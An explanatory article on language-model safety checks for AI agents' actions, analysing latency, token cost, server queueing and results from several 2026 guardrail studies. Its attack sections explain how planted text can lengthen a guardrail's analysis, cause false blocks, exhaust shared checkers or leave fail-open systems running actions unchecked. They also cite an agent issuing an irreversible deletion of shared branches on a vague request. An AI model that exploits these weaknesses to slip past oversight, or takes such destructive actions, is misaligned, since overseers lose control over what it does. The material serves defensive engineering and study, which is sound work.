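# Language-model safety checks on AI agents' actions: latency, cost and exposure to denial-of-service

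## What a language-model check on an agent's actions is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a surrounding program runs that action through a tool, and the model gets the result and chooses again. Its tools may let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or move money. Some of these actions do lasting harm when the model chooses badly, so developers add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's own reasoning that allow or block an input, an output or an action. Before a risky command, a person used to do this check by clicking "approve". Increasingly, a separate call to a language model examines the proposed command and returns a verdict before anything runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), such a check is now standard in the company's coding agent.

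The agent has to wait for the check's verdict, and somebody has to pay for the extra model call and provide the servers for it. The delay, expense and server capacity needed depend on what the check reads, where it is placed and how much it writes.

### One command, from proposal to result

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the service that runs the model, which translates the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces output tokens from these input tokens, and the service turns them back into text and returns it to the harness. That text is either an answer to the user or a tool call, such as a request to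 run a shell command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model answers the user without requesting another tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that fits this loop. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base; some are on the user's own machine and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them.

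Without a guardrail, the harness would run that command immediately, but with one it first sends the command and some of the conversation to the checking model. Anthropic designed its check to block this deletion because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent then receives a refusal with a reason in place of the command's output, and it can look for a safer route or ask the user. If the check had allowed the command, the harness would have run it, appended the output and carried on.

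Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, write the same arrangement formally. At step $t$ the trajectory $\tau_t$ holds the user's task, everything the agent has observed, its memory and its earlier actions. The guardrail $G$ receives the trajectory together with the proposed action $a_t$, wrapped in a prompt template $T$, and produces a response

$$r_t = G(T(\tau_t, a_t)),$$

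which contains a verdict, allow or block. On this definition the input to the check grows with every step. Part of it is also text from strangers, since the agent's observations include web pages, repository files and messages from other agents.

Developers shorten the trajectory in different ways before passing it to the check. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and all tool outputs, so its check receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex gets a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs, plus the exact request. An experimental guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call and the tool's declared format, and returns a short structured "Allow" or "Block". These choices determine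 how much text the check must process each time and whether text that an outsider put in a file can reach the checking model directly.

### Where a check can sit

Claude Code has checks in three places. A probe scans file contents, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context, and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to hijack the agent. A second check reviews the agent's actions, as with the branch deletion. The remaining checks cover hand-offs, where an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent. The delegated task is reviewed before the subagent starts, because from inside the subagent every instruction looks as though it came from the user. When the subagent finishes, the check reviews its full action history, in case something it read corrupted it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each action the subagent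 takes also goes through the same review as the parent's. A job split among several subagents therefore adds checks before and after each subagent's work, as well as on its actions.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such controls, makes finer divisions. It defines eight interception points between the agent's start-up and shutdown, inclusive, with one before and one after every model call and every tool call.

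A check can only judge what passes through the point where it is placed. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) counted 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect. By their analysis, five of these bypass every control placed above the operating system's kernel, including a background process that keeps running after the command that launched it has returned. Their test workload exercised only four of the 15 routes, so most of the analysis rests on reasoning about designs. Still, a guardrail's cost per task can look low partly because many actions never reach it.

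A check is synchronous if the agent must wait for it before the action runs, and asynchronous if it runs during or after the action. OpenAI's toolkit offers a similar choice for input guardrails. By default, they start at the same time as the agent, which keeps delay low, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail is triggered. The other setting makes the agent wait until the guardrail has finished.

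Running the check in parallel adds almost no delay to plain text generation. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* suggests starting a moderation check and the main answer together and cancelling the answer if the check fails. The program can discard the answer because nobody has seen it yet. Actions can be harder to undo, since the program cannot take back an email it has sent and may not be able to restore a branch on a shared server. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists debugging, audit and recovery among the uses of checks made after an action. But to prevent an action, the check must finish before the action happens. This puts the check on the action path, the sequence of operations that must finish before the agent's chosen action takes effect, so the time it takes is added to the action's delay.

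### Rules, classifiers and written reasoning

A rule-based check uses fixed code or a set of patterns and doesn't call a model. It makes a decision based on features such as the tool's name, the file path or a forbidden keyword. Claude Code uses such rules for easy cases, allowing most file reads and most edits inside the project directory without a model check.

A classifier guardrail is a model that returns a score or a very short verdict without written reasoning. Microsoft offers such guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Classification models there grade content for risks such as violence, and the customer sets the severity at which the system intervenes. A reasoning guardrail is a language model that can read the same material but writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Anthropic uses both, though it calls the whole system a classifier. A model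 first gives a one-token yes or no, and a second pass reasons in writing only if that answer flags the action. A cascade is a chain like this, in which a cheap check handles most cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one.

Designers turned to language models because the danger of an action often depends on its context. The command that deletes a branch is the same whether or not the user wanted the branch deleted. Anthropic gives the example of a push, the command that uploads code, which is routine when the code goes to the team's private repository but a leak when it goes to a public one. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a credential for the chat service Slack. Using it to post a meeting summary is harmless unless the agent has read a confidential document. Traditional access control can check whether the credential may call the service, but not whether the call is still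 safe given everything the agent has accessed.

Classifiers built to moderate text have a related weakness. Llama Guard, for example, is a family of small open models that sort text into categories of harm. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), its verdict on a command that erases an entire file system will depend on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the command can't be undone.

Keyword filters cannot reason about whether an action is safe in context, as Zhou and colleagues write of rule-based guardrails in general, but the better rule systems can do so to some extent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a checker that evaluates tool calls against formal policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and those policies can refer to the state of the database, earlier actions and prior authorisation. This suits a shop's refund policy, where somebody can write down the conditions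 and the system stores the relevant facts. It helps much less in deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers a shared server. *ClawGuard* (2026) keeps the rules and refers such ambiguous calls to the user, so the agent again has to wait for a person, which the model was meant to avoid.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewing agent in Codex "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. It also gives up speed for security compared with letting the agent run unchecked.

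### How a model call spends its time

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the input tokens, many of them in parallel, and stores intermediate results for each. During decode, it generates the output tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026), a feasibility study for running models on satellites, uses 10 milliseconds per output token as its example. At that speed, generating a one-token verdict takes 10 milliseconds, and generating a page of analysis, roughly 600 tokens, takes six seconds. In both cases, network transfer, any queue at the server and prefill add a delay before the first token appears.

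The latency model in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a work on how providers might charge for speed, puts the two stages into one expression:

$$L = (ax^2 + bx + c) + y\,(d + eB + fBx)$$

Here $x$ is the number of input tokens, $y$ is the number of output tokens and $B$ is the number of requests the server is handling at once. The other letters are constants estimated for each model and machine. The first bracket is the prefill time and the second is the time per output token. Since $y$ multiplies the whole second bracket, an analysis twice as long takes twice as long to write. Because of the terms with $B$, each output token also takes longer on a busy server, especially when transcripts are long.

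OpenAI's rule of thumb is consistent with this. Halving the output may cut the delay by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. The rule suits calls that generate a lot of output, and OpenAI makes an exception for very large contexts. But a check that returns a one-token verdict on a long agent transcript has almost no output to shorten, so nearly all of its delay comes from prefill, queueing and the network round trip.

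Prompt caching reduces the prefill part. The provider keeps the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. This suits agent loops, where each new prompt is normally the previous one with text added at the end. A check that receives the same growing transcript can also benefit, but one that receives a freshly selected excerpt each time may lose most of the saving. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the time to the first output token by up to 80%. On its recent models, OpenAI charges at least 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens, then a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price to reuse them. Caching does not reduce the time or cost of output, because the model still has to generate every token of a new analysis.

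A guardrail's overhead is the extra time, tokens or money it adds. Overhead needs to be compared with the time or resources the action itself uses, since three seconds is a long wait before listing a directory but hardly noticeable before a twenty-minute build.

### When the verdict is late or never comes

The call to the checking model can time out, hit a server error or return something the harness cannot parse. The system then needs a rule for whether to run the action without a verdict. A fail-open system runs it, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Claude Code fails closed when its server returns no verdict, and OpenAI recommends the same for sensitive cybersecurity tools. Overloading the check therefore blocks the agent's risky actions in a fail-closed system and lets them run unchecked in a fail-open one.

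This gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable or too slow to be useful to its legitimate users. The familiar kind floods a server with requests. A language model can also be attacked with a single text chosen to trigger a very long response, because the amount of computation it does depends on its input. Zhou and colleagues define the attack as a search for the input that maximises a quantity such as output length or delay. The measure of success is amplification, the ratio of the guardrail's work or delay under attack to that on a comparable harmless input.

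In principle, a reasoning guardrail seems vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks, because nothing in its basic design fixes the length of its analysis in advance, it may have to read text that outsiders wrote, and the agent waits until it finishes. Where several agents share one guardrail server, short requests can get stuck behind a long one (head-of-line blocking), which delays even users who never encountered the attacker's text. Researchers have already demonstrated attacks of this type. A one-token classifier produces no analysis for an attacker to lengthen, but an attacker might still cause it to block harmless actions (false positives), which also stops the user's work.

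Any such check can be assessed by how much time and money it takes, both in ordinary use and when an attacker tries to make it slow or expensive.

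## The arithmetic of waiting time, cost and server load

### Waiting time per task

Suppose an agent needs $n$ steps to finish a task, the harness sends a share $f$ of those steps to a synchronous check, and each check takes $g$ seconds. The checks then add

$$T_{\text{added}} = n \times f \times g$$

seconds to the task. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, timed an agent at 3.75 seconds per step and their guard model at 1.57 seconds per check. At those speeds a 20-step task takes 75 seconds without checks and 106 seconds with a check on every step. If fixed rules settle the easy cases and only 30% of steps need the model, the checks add about 9 seconds.

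In this example the slowdown is 42%. If each step also included a one-minute test run, the same check would add only about 2.5%.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing regulatory obligations while an agent runs, objects to using a second model call as a check. Besanson argues that a check should take no longer than about the time of a tool call, because a model call would double the delay of each step and be as unpredictable as the model it supervises. The delay doubles only if the checker is as slow as the agent, and the 4-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used took less than half the agent's time. Besanson assumes that a strong agent model takes tens of seconds per step, and a 1.57-second check adds 8% to a 20-second step. The speed objection is therefore fairly weak for small checkers, but the objection about unpredictability still applies.

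The mean check time also doesn't show how often a task will meet a slow check. If 1% of checks take 30 seconds, a task with 20 checks has an 18% chance of meeting at least one of them, and a task with 50 checks has about a 40% chance. When the agent proposes several tool calls at once, running the checks in parallel means it waits only for the slowest one, though the operator still pays for them all.

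### Average and worst case in a cascade

Suppose the cheap check in a cascade takes $t_1$ seconds, the slower one takes $t_2$ seconds, and a share $p$ of actions (the escalation rate) reaches the slower one. The expected time per action is

$$E[T] = t_1 + p\,t_2.$$

With $t_1 = 0.2$, $t_2 = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, this comes to 0.5 seconds, a sixth of the time the slow check would take alone. If every step of a 20-step task is checked, the cascade saves 50 seconds.

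An attacker who can get every action flagged sets $p$ to 1, and the time per action rises to 3.2 seconds. This is 6.4 times the normal average, and 16 times as long as a harmless action takes when it passes at the first stage. A cascade lowers the average time but slightly raises the worst case, because the agent now waits for the first check as well.

The cascade above is still faster on average than the slow check alone whenever $p$ is below $1 - t_1/t_2$, which is 93%, so it would save time even under a fairly successful attack. The danger is that an operator who measures an average of 0.5 seconds and buys only enough servers for that load will run out of capacity if the average rises to 3.2 seconds.

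### Tokens and money

The bill depends on how much each check reads and writes. If every step adds $d$ tokens to the transcript and the check rereads the whole transcript each time, check number $k$ reads $kd$ tokens. Over $n$ checks the total is

$$d\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and every check reads the full transcript, 50 checks read 1.275 million input tokens and 100 checks read 5.05 million. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the tokens read. The agent also rereads the transcript at each step, so its own cost already grows with the square of task length. At the same price per token, the checks roughly double that cost.

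*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses sample prices of 50 cents per million input tokens and 1.50 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, the input for the 50 checks costs about 64 cents. If each check produces a 600-token analysis, the output for all 50 costs 4.5 cents. Generating the output takes most of the time, however, so an operator should reduce the input to save money and the output to shorten the wait.

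Prompt caching reduces the cost of reading input. If storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price and rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price, the 50,000 new tokens in the 50-step task cost as much as 62,500 ordinary ones. The other 1.225 million tokens are rereads and cost as much as 122,500. The total is equivalent to 185,000 tokens, or about 9 cents, which is 85% less than without caching. Part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, though with a smaller coefficient, so a 100-step task costs 3.4 times as much as a 50-step one even when every reread comes from the cache.

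Shortening the transcript can make caching less effective. Suppose each check covers only the last 20 steps and the proposed action, at most 21,000 tokens. From the 22nd check onwards, the oldest step drops out each time, so the prompt no longer matches what the provider has stored. The last 29 checks of a 50-step task then process 609,000 tokens at full price, which costs more than three times as much as rereading the entire transcript from the cache. A check on the short excerpt becomes cheaper than a cached check on the full history only after about 200 steps. Removing material once, before it enters the checker's transcript, avoids this problem because the beginning of the prompt stays the same.

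### Checks that queue for a shared server

So far every check has started as soon as the agent asked for it. When several agents share a checking server, a check may first have to wait for others to finish. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, model such a server as a queue with random, independent arrivals, one request in service at a time, and service in order of arrival. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of requests arriving per second and $S$ the time one request takes, which varies. The utilisation, or share of time the server is busy, is $\rho = \lambda E[S]$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before service begins:

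$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The formula follows from adding up what a newly arrived check has to wait for. With probability $\rho$, another check is in progress, and the rest of it takes $E[S^2]/(2E[S])$ on average. The new check also waits for the $\lambda W$ checks that are in the queue on average, each of which takes $E[S]$ on average. So $W = \rho E[S^2]/(2E[S]) + \lambda W E[S]$, and solving for $W$ gives the formula. The squared term appears because a new check is more likely to arrive during a long check than a short one, and a long check has more time left to run on average.

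A server that receives 0.5 checks per second and needs exactly 1 second for each is busy half the time, and the mean wait is 0.5 seconds. The mean wait rises if a small share of the checks take 30 seconds instead.

| Share of checks that take 30 s | Mean time per check | Utilisation | Mean wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 s | 50% | 0.5 s |
| 1% | 1.29 s | 65% | 7 s |
| 2% | 1.58 s | 79% | 23 s |
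| 3% | 1.87 s | 94% | 108 s |
| above about 3.4% | above 2 s | above 100% | grows without limit |

In the row with 1% long checks, the server's total work rises by 29%, but the mean wait rises fourteenfold. Most of the longer wait comes from variability in how long checks take. If every check took 1.29 seconds, the total work would be the same, but the mean wait would be 1.2 seconds. The mean wait rises linearly with the usual measure of this variability, the squared coefficient of variation, $v = \text{Var}(S)/E[S]^2$. With 1% long checks, $v$ is about 5. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a proposal for scheduling requests on a server that runs one at a time, puts $v$ at about 0.2–0.5 for conventional web serving and above 1 for realistic mixes of language-model requests.

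The cascade described earlier has the same problem even when nobody attacks it. Its checks average 0.5 seconds, but some take 0.2 seconds and others take 3.2. At one action per second, the mean wait on a single server is 1.06 seconds, against 0.25 seconds if every check took exactly 0.5. At that rate, the server becomes unstable once the mean check time, $0.2 + 3p$ for an escalation rate $p$, exceeds 1 second, so an attacker can overwhelm it by raising the escalation rate from 10% to about 27%.

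Small changes in processing time matter most on a busy server. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) calculates that, in a simpler queue at 90% utilisation, taking one millisecond off each request shortens the mean response time by 100 milliseconds. Adding a millisecond lengthens it by a similar amount.

Limiting the length of checks reduces the squared term. If the server cuts off the 30-second checks in the example at 5 seconds, the mean wait falls from 7 seconds to about 0.65, and the share of long checks needed to make the queue unstable rises from 3.4% to 25%. Ozbas and Bastopcu describe earlier work in which a maximum output length for ordinary requests shortened queues considerably and affected only a small fraction of responses. Their own model gives each type of request its own budget of reasoning tokens, because each additional token takes the same time but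 improves accuracy less than the one before. However, a guardrail analysis that stops at the limit may not have reached a verdict.

### Batches, several servers and agents that wait

Unlike this textbook queue, real model servers process many requests at once in a batch, and each request runs more slowly as the batch grows. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool for pools of GPUs (the processors that run the models), puts the time to generate one token for each request in a batch of $b$ at $8 + 0.65\,b$ milliseconds, for a 70-billion-parameter model on one type of GPU. A request running alone gets a token every 8.65 milliseconds. In a batch of 32, it gets one every 28.8 milliseconds, so a 600-token analysis takes 17 seconds instead of 5, but the server as a whole generates almost ten times as many tokens per second.

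Batching therefore shortens the wait in the queue but slows the service. In the queueing model that *Mind the Delay* (2026) uses to route requests among servers, the queueing delay shrinks geometrically as the number of slots grows. In the limit, both the delay and each request's share of the server approach zero. Which kind of delay matters depends on the type of check. A classifier gives its verdict in a single token, but a reasoning guardrail usually gives its verdict after hundreds of tokens of analysis, each slowed by batching.

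A long request therefore occupies one slot while the other slots keep serving requests. Wang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model, a batch size of 16 and vLLM, a widely used serving program. When attackers supplied 50–75% of the requests and made them run very long, ordinary users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, adding about 3 seconds to a 600-token analysis. Wang and colleagues also prove that, while memory is available and utilisation stays below $1 - 1/B$ for batch size $B$, a long request delays another user's first token on average by at most its own prefill time divided by $B$, however long its output runs.

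Both conditions can fail. The stored intermediate results of all running requests share the server's memory, so long requests gradually fill it. When the next request in line needs more memory than is free, a scheduler that admits requests strictly in order of arrival also holds back the smaller requests behind it, and head-of-line blocking returns. Whether one long check delays the other agents therefore depends on how full the server's memory already is. This probably explains why Zhou and colleagues reported such blocking on a shared guardrail while Wang and colleagues found almost none under their first set of attacks.

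Adding servers that draw from a common queue helps for a related reason, since a long check then blocks only one of them. *inference-fleet-sim* uses a standard approximation for $c$ parallel servers, each completing $\mu$ requests per second on average:

$$W_{99} \approx \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu(1-\rho)} \cdot \frac{1+v}{2} \cdot \ln 100.$$

Here $\rho$ is the utilisation of each server, $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that all servers are busy when a request arrives, and $W_{99}$ is the wait that 1% of requests exceed. Without the last factor, the expression gives the mean wait. For one server where 1% of checks are long, the mean wait is 7 seconds, as in the table, and $W_{99}$ is about 32 seconds. With ten servers and ten times the traffic, the mean wait drops to 0.16 seconds.

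If traffic grows along with capacity, neither pooling nor batching changes the point at which the system runs out. Ten servers that receive 5 checks per second still become unstable when more than 3.4% of checks take 30 seconds. So a large service shows little sign of trouble until it is close to the limit, and then its queue grows quickly.

These formulas predict average waits better than extreme ones. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2026) approximates a batching engine as several parallel servers, with their number set by the token budget or the available memory. It uses this approximation only to explain trends in the mean delay and relies on a simulator for tail latency. Production traffic is also burstier than the formulas assume, which makes real waits longer than predicted.

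An agent waiting for a verdict sends no further actions, whereas the textbook queue also assumes that requests keep arriving however long it gets. This difference helps the operator by limiting the queue's length. With 20 agents that each work for 3.75 seconds between checks, and one server that takes 1 second per check, the queue never holds more than 20 requests. Once it settles, the server completes one check per second and each agent gets a check every 20 seconds, instead of every 4.75 seconds with a server to itself. Nothing crashes, but the agents run at about a quarter of their normal speed. By the same rough arithmetic, a server that runs one check at a time can serve fewer than five such agents before they start delaying each other badly.

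### When the check becomes a target

For a checking service with room for $c$ checks at a time, the load can be written as

$$\rho = \frac{A \times f \times s}{c},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions per second that all agents propose, $f$ is the share of them that go to the check and $s$ is the mean number of seconds each check takes.

If $f$ and $s$ are fixed, the check only multiplies the load that the agents already create. With the timings given at the start, an action takes 5.32 seconds of model time instead of 3.75. An attacker who tries to exhaust a shared pool of servers by starting agent tasks therefore needs about 30% fewer tasks than before, and the operator can restore the old margin by buying 42% more capacity. The check adds expense but hardly creates a new kind of weakness, even as the transcript grows, because the agent's own reading grows in step with the guardrail's.

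A new weakness appears when text from outside determines how much work a check does, several agents share the checking capacity, and each agent has to wait for its verdict. Someone who never sends the service a request can then slow down users by putting text in a document that one agent will read, even if those users never saw the document. If outsiders' text has no influence on $s$, the attacker has to generate more traffic, as in any flood. If every agent has its own checking capacity, a poisoned document stalls only the agents that read it. If agents don't wait for verdicts, a long check costs money but doesn't delay anyone.

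An attacker can cause **more checks** by raising $A$ or $f$. Sending many requests raises $A$, as does making a running agent take extra steps. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier attacks that add steps by chaining tool calls, and note that these require control over something like a tool and that planting text is not enough. An attacker might also raise $f$ by steering the agent towards actions that the fixed rules don't exempt. In the 20-step example, checking all steps instead of 30% of them increases the added time from 9 seconds to 31. Because $f$ can't exceed 1, the operator can calculate the maximum effect of this steering in advance.

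**More work per check** raises $s$. The extra work can come from longer inputs, more escalations in a cascade or longer written analyses. The model's context size limits input length, and the escalation rate can't exceed 1, but an analysis can run until the model stops or the server cuts it off. Zhou and colleagues got guardrails to write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. Because waiting time depends on the square of the service time, an attacker gains more by making a few checks very long than by making all of them slightly longer.

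Wrong refusals can delay or stop a task even when the server is not under load. If the check wrongly blocks each attempt at a harmless action with independent probability $q$, and the agent retries until it gets through, a task of $n$ steps takes $n/(1-q)$ attempts on average. At $q$ = 5%, the 20-step task takes about 21 attempts and 112 seconds instead of 106. At 50%, it takes 40 attempts and 213 seconds. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, since the text that triggered one is normally still in the transcript on the next attempt. This pushes $q$ close to 1 for the affected action, and the task may never finish.

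Overload can cause refusals. Besanson analyses systems that refer some actions to human operators and deny any action that nobody reviews within a set time, for example 600 seconds for a large purchase order. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per case on average, with times that vary as in the simplest queueing model. At 15 cases an hour, the mean wait is two minutes. At 27 an hour, it would be 18 minutes, so many harmless orders would reach the time limit and fail. An 80% increase in referrals would be enough to cause this, and monitoring of the model servers would show nothing unusual.

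### Floods and inflated bills

The most familiar of these attacks relies on sheer volume. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers it in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry defines unbounded consumption as an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (model calls). Results can include outages, financial loss, degraded service and theft of the model through repeated queries. Examples include floods of inputs of varying length, repeated requests that make the service unavailable to legitimate users, and queries chosen to be unusually demanding.

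According to Sauter's *Beyond DoS*, the entry replaced "Model Denial of Service" from the 2023 list. The broader name also covers attacks that never cause an outage. In one of these, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet", the attacker generates so many operations on a pay-per-use service that the bill becomes unsustainable. This term fits attacks on a guardrail running on a commercial provider's servers, since the provider may have ample capacity to process the attacker's requests and charge for all of them.

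If a public application starts an agent task for anyone who asks, and each task involves 50 checks on a growing transcript, then at the earlier prices 10,000 unwanted tasks cost about 6,400 dollars in checking, or about 925 dollars with caching. The agent's own calls cost extra. Planted text can raise the bill without any extra tasks if the check reads tool outputs. For example, a 100,000-token file that the agent opens at step 10 of 50 appears in the input of 40 later checks. That adds 4 million tokens, three times what all the checks would otherwise have read, and costs 2 dollars uncached or about 26 cents cached. If the analyses written by all 50 checks grew from 600 tokens to 18,000, the task would cost an extra 1.31 dollars, and the agent would be delayed for far longer than by the large file.

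OWASP's recommended defences include limits on input size and the number of queued actions, request quotas for each user, timeouts, and designs that keep part of the service working under heavy load. Quotas work well against floods, where the traffic comes from the attacker's own accounts. They are much less effective against planted text, because the expensive checks then come from legitimate users whose agents opened a file containing it. A cap on total spending would limit the loss in both cases, but the guardrail would stop working once the cap was reached, so the attack would cause an outage instead of a large bill.

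Unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition drew on thousands of real security incidents as well as expert opinion. The higher rank suggests that practitioners take the problem more seriously, but it isn't evidence of attacks on guardrails. The category ranges from copied models to crashed chatbots, and none of the six attack scenarios in the 2025 entry involves exhausting a safety check.

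Neither of the two attack studies used here tests how soon a flood aimed at a guardrail would overload it compared with the agent it protects. Zhou and colleagues lengthen individual checks, and Wang and colleagues load a general-purpose model server. The evidence on plain request volume therefore comes from the queueing arithmetic and from long experience with floods against other online services. Both suggest that a guardrail would be overloaded before the agent only if its operator had bought too little capacity for it. Experiments that flood a guardrail directly would settle the question.

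## Measured overhead on ordinary tasks

To apply this arithmetic to a real agent, an operator needs to know how many checks a task involves, how long each one takes and what the agent does after a refusal. Several research groups measured these in 2026, mostly while testing guardrails they had designed. The guardrails added from a few per cent of the agent's own working time to more than three times that working time.

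### Five test set-ups

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a low overhead for a 4-billion-parameter guard model that writes four to seven sentences about each proposed tool call and then labels the call safe or unsafe. The guard checked every tool call on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does jobs such as managing email and booking travel, and the data it reads may contain planted instructions. On average, each check took 599.9 milliseconds and produced 195.5 tokens. With 4.22 checks per task, the guard took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total task time.

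That total includes the guard's own time. The other tests measure overhead relative to an unguarded agent's time, which gives a larger percentage for the same delay. Measured that way, StepGuard adds about 8% to a task that would otherwise take roughly 32 seconds.

The timings in the earlier examples, 1.57 seconds per check and 3.75 seconds per agent step, come from 50 test cases with 277 tool-use steps in total. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the agent and ran their guard, Safety Sentry, on a single Nvidia A40, a fairly old data-centre GPU. On the same GPU, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step, but it outputs only a safe-or-unsafe label, while Safety Sentry gives a decision, a reason and, when it refers an action to the user, a question for them.

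In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a guardrail called TRIAD raised an agent's mean time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including any replanning, on Agent Security Bench, a set of short tool-use tasks. TRIAD returns one of three verdicts: "proceed" runs the action, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" sends the agent a written analysis and asks it to plan the step again. The guard then checks the new plan, and a step can go through this loop up to three times. The guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and the agent, Qwen3-32B, ran on two more.

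*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) works at a lower level, checking the system calls that a program makes when an agent runs a command. System calls are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. AgentBouncer settles most of them with fixed rules or by reusing an earlier decision, and a language model judges the rest while the program waits. On 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, AgentBouncer raised the mean time per task by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds, and the model bill by 38%. The language model made an average of 7.8 decisions per task.

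Several other guardrails were tested on the same tasks. AgentSentinel monitors security-relevant events, has a model judge each one after it has happened, and kills the process if the verdict is "unsafe". It made 63.7 model calls per task and added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost. AgentSpec uses only fixed rules. The agent, AgentBouncer and AgentSentinel all used GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning.

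*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests a guard for customer-service agents that have to follow a company's written policy. The guard reads the policy and the conversation before any tool call that changes something, such as cancelling a booking, but doesn't check calls that only look something up. In the main test, the guard and the agent used the same model (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro), and each agent attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Overhead was measured partly in extra turns of conversation. On tasks that required a change, the guard added 3.8 turns with GPT-5.4, 1.7 with Sonnet and 3.0 with Gemini, to conversations that took 18 to 23 turns without it.

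The table below shows added time and cost relative to the same agent without a guardrail, unless noted otherwise in the cell. Figures marked "est." are calculated from the published numbers.

| Guardrail | Kind of check | Checks per task | Time per check | Added time | Added cost | Guard hardware | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4B model, written analysis | 4.22 | 0.60 s | 8% (est.) | – | not stated | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
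| Safety Sentry | 4B model, short reason | 5.5 (est.) | 1.57 s | 42% per step | – | one A40 | GPT-5.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B classifier | 5.5 (est.) | 0.15 s | 4% per step (est.) | – | one A40 | GPT-5.5 |
| TRIAD | 9B model, written analysis, replanning | one or more per step | 4–5 s (est.) | 271% per step (est.) | – | one A100 | Qwen3-32B |
| AgentBouncer | rules, then a general model | 7.8 | 3.3 s | 79% | 38% | provider's servers | GPT-5.6 Luna |
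| AgentSentinel | general model, after the event | 63.7 | 3.4 s (est.) | 356% | 364% | provider's servers | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules | no model calls | – | −2% | 12% | – | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| PolicyGuard | general model, written checklist | 1.2–1.6 (est.) | – | 10–20% more turns (est.) | at least 13% of the total (est.) | provider's servers | GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The −2% for AgentSpec is probably noise. Joos and Pradel also tried a single Llama Guard 4 check at the start of each task. It blocked none of the harmless tasks, yet the agent finished 6% sooner than with no guardrail. An extra check can't speed up an agent it never interferes with, so differences of a few per cent in this test mean little.

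The checks that vendors advertise as taking a few milliseconds are generally rules or small classifiers, so their latencies are not comparable with those of models that write out a reason.

### How many decisions reach the model

The clearest comparison is between AgentBouncer and AgentSentinel, because they were tested on the same tasks with the same agent and model. AgentSentinel added about 214 seconds per task over 63.7 model calls, or 3.4 seconds per call. That is almost the same as the 3.3 seconds that Joos and Pradel measured for one AgentBouncer decision, so AgentSentinel's large overhead seems to come from the number of calls.

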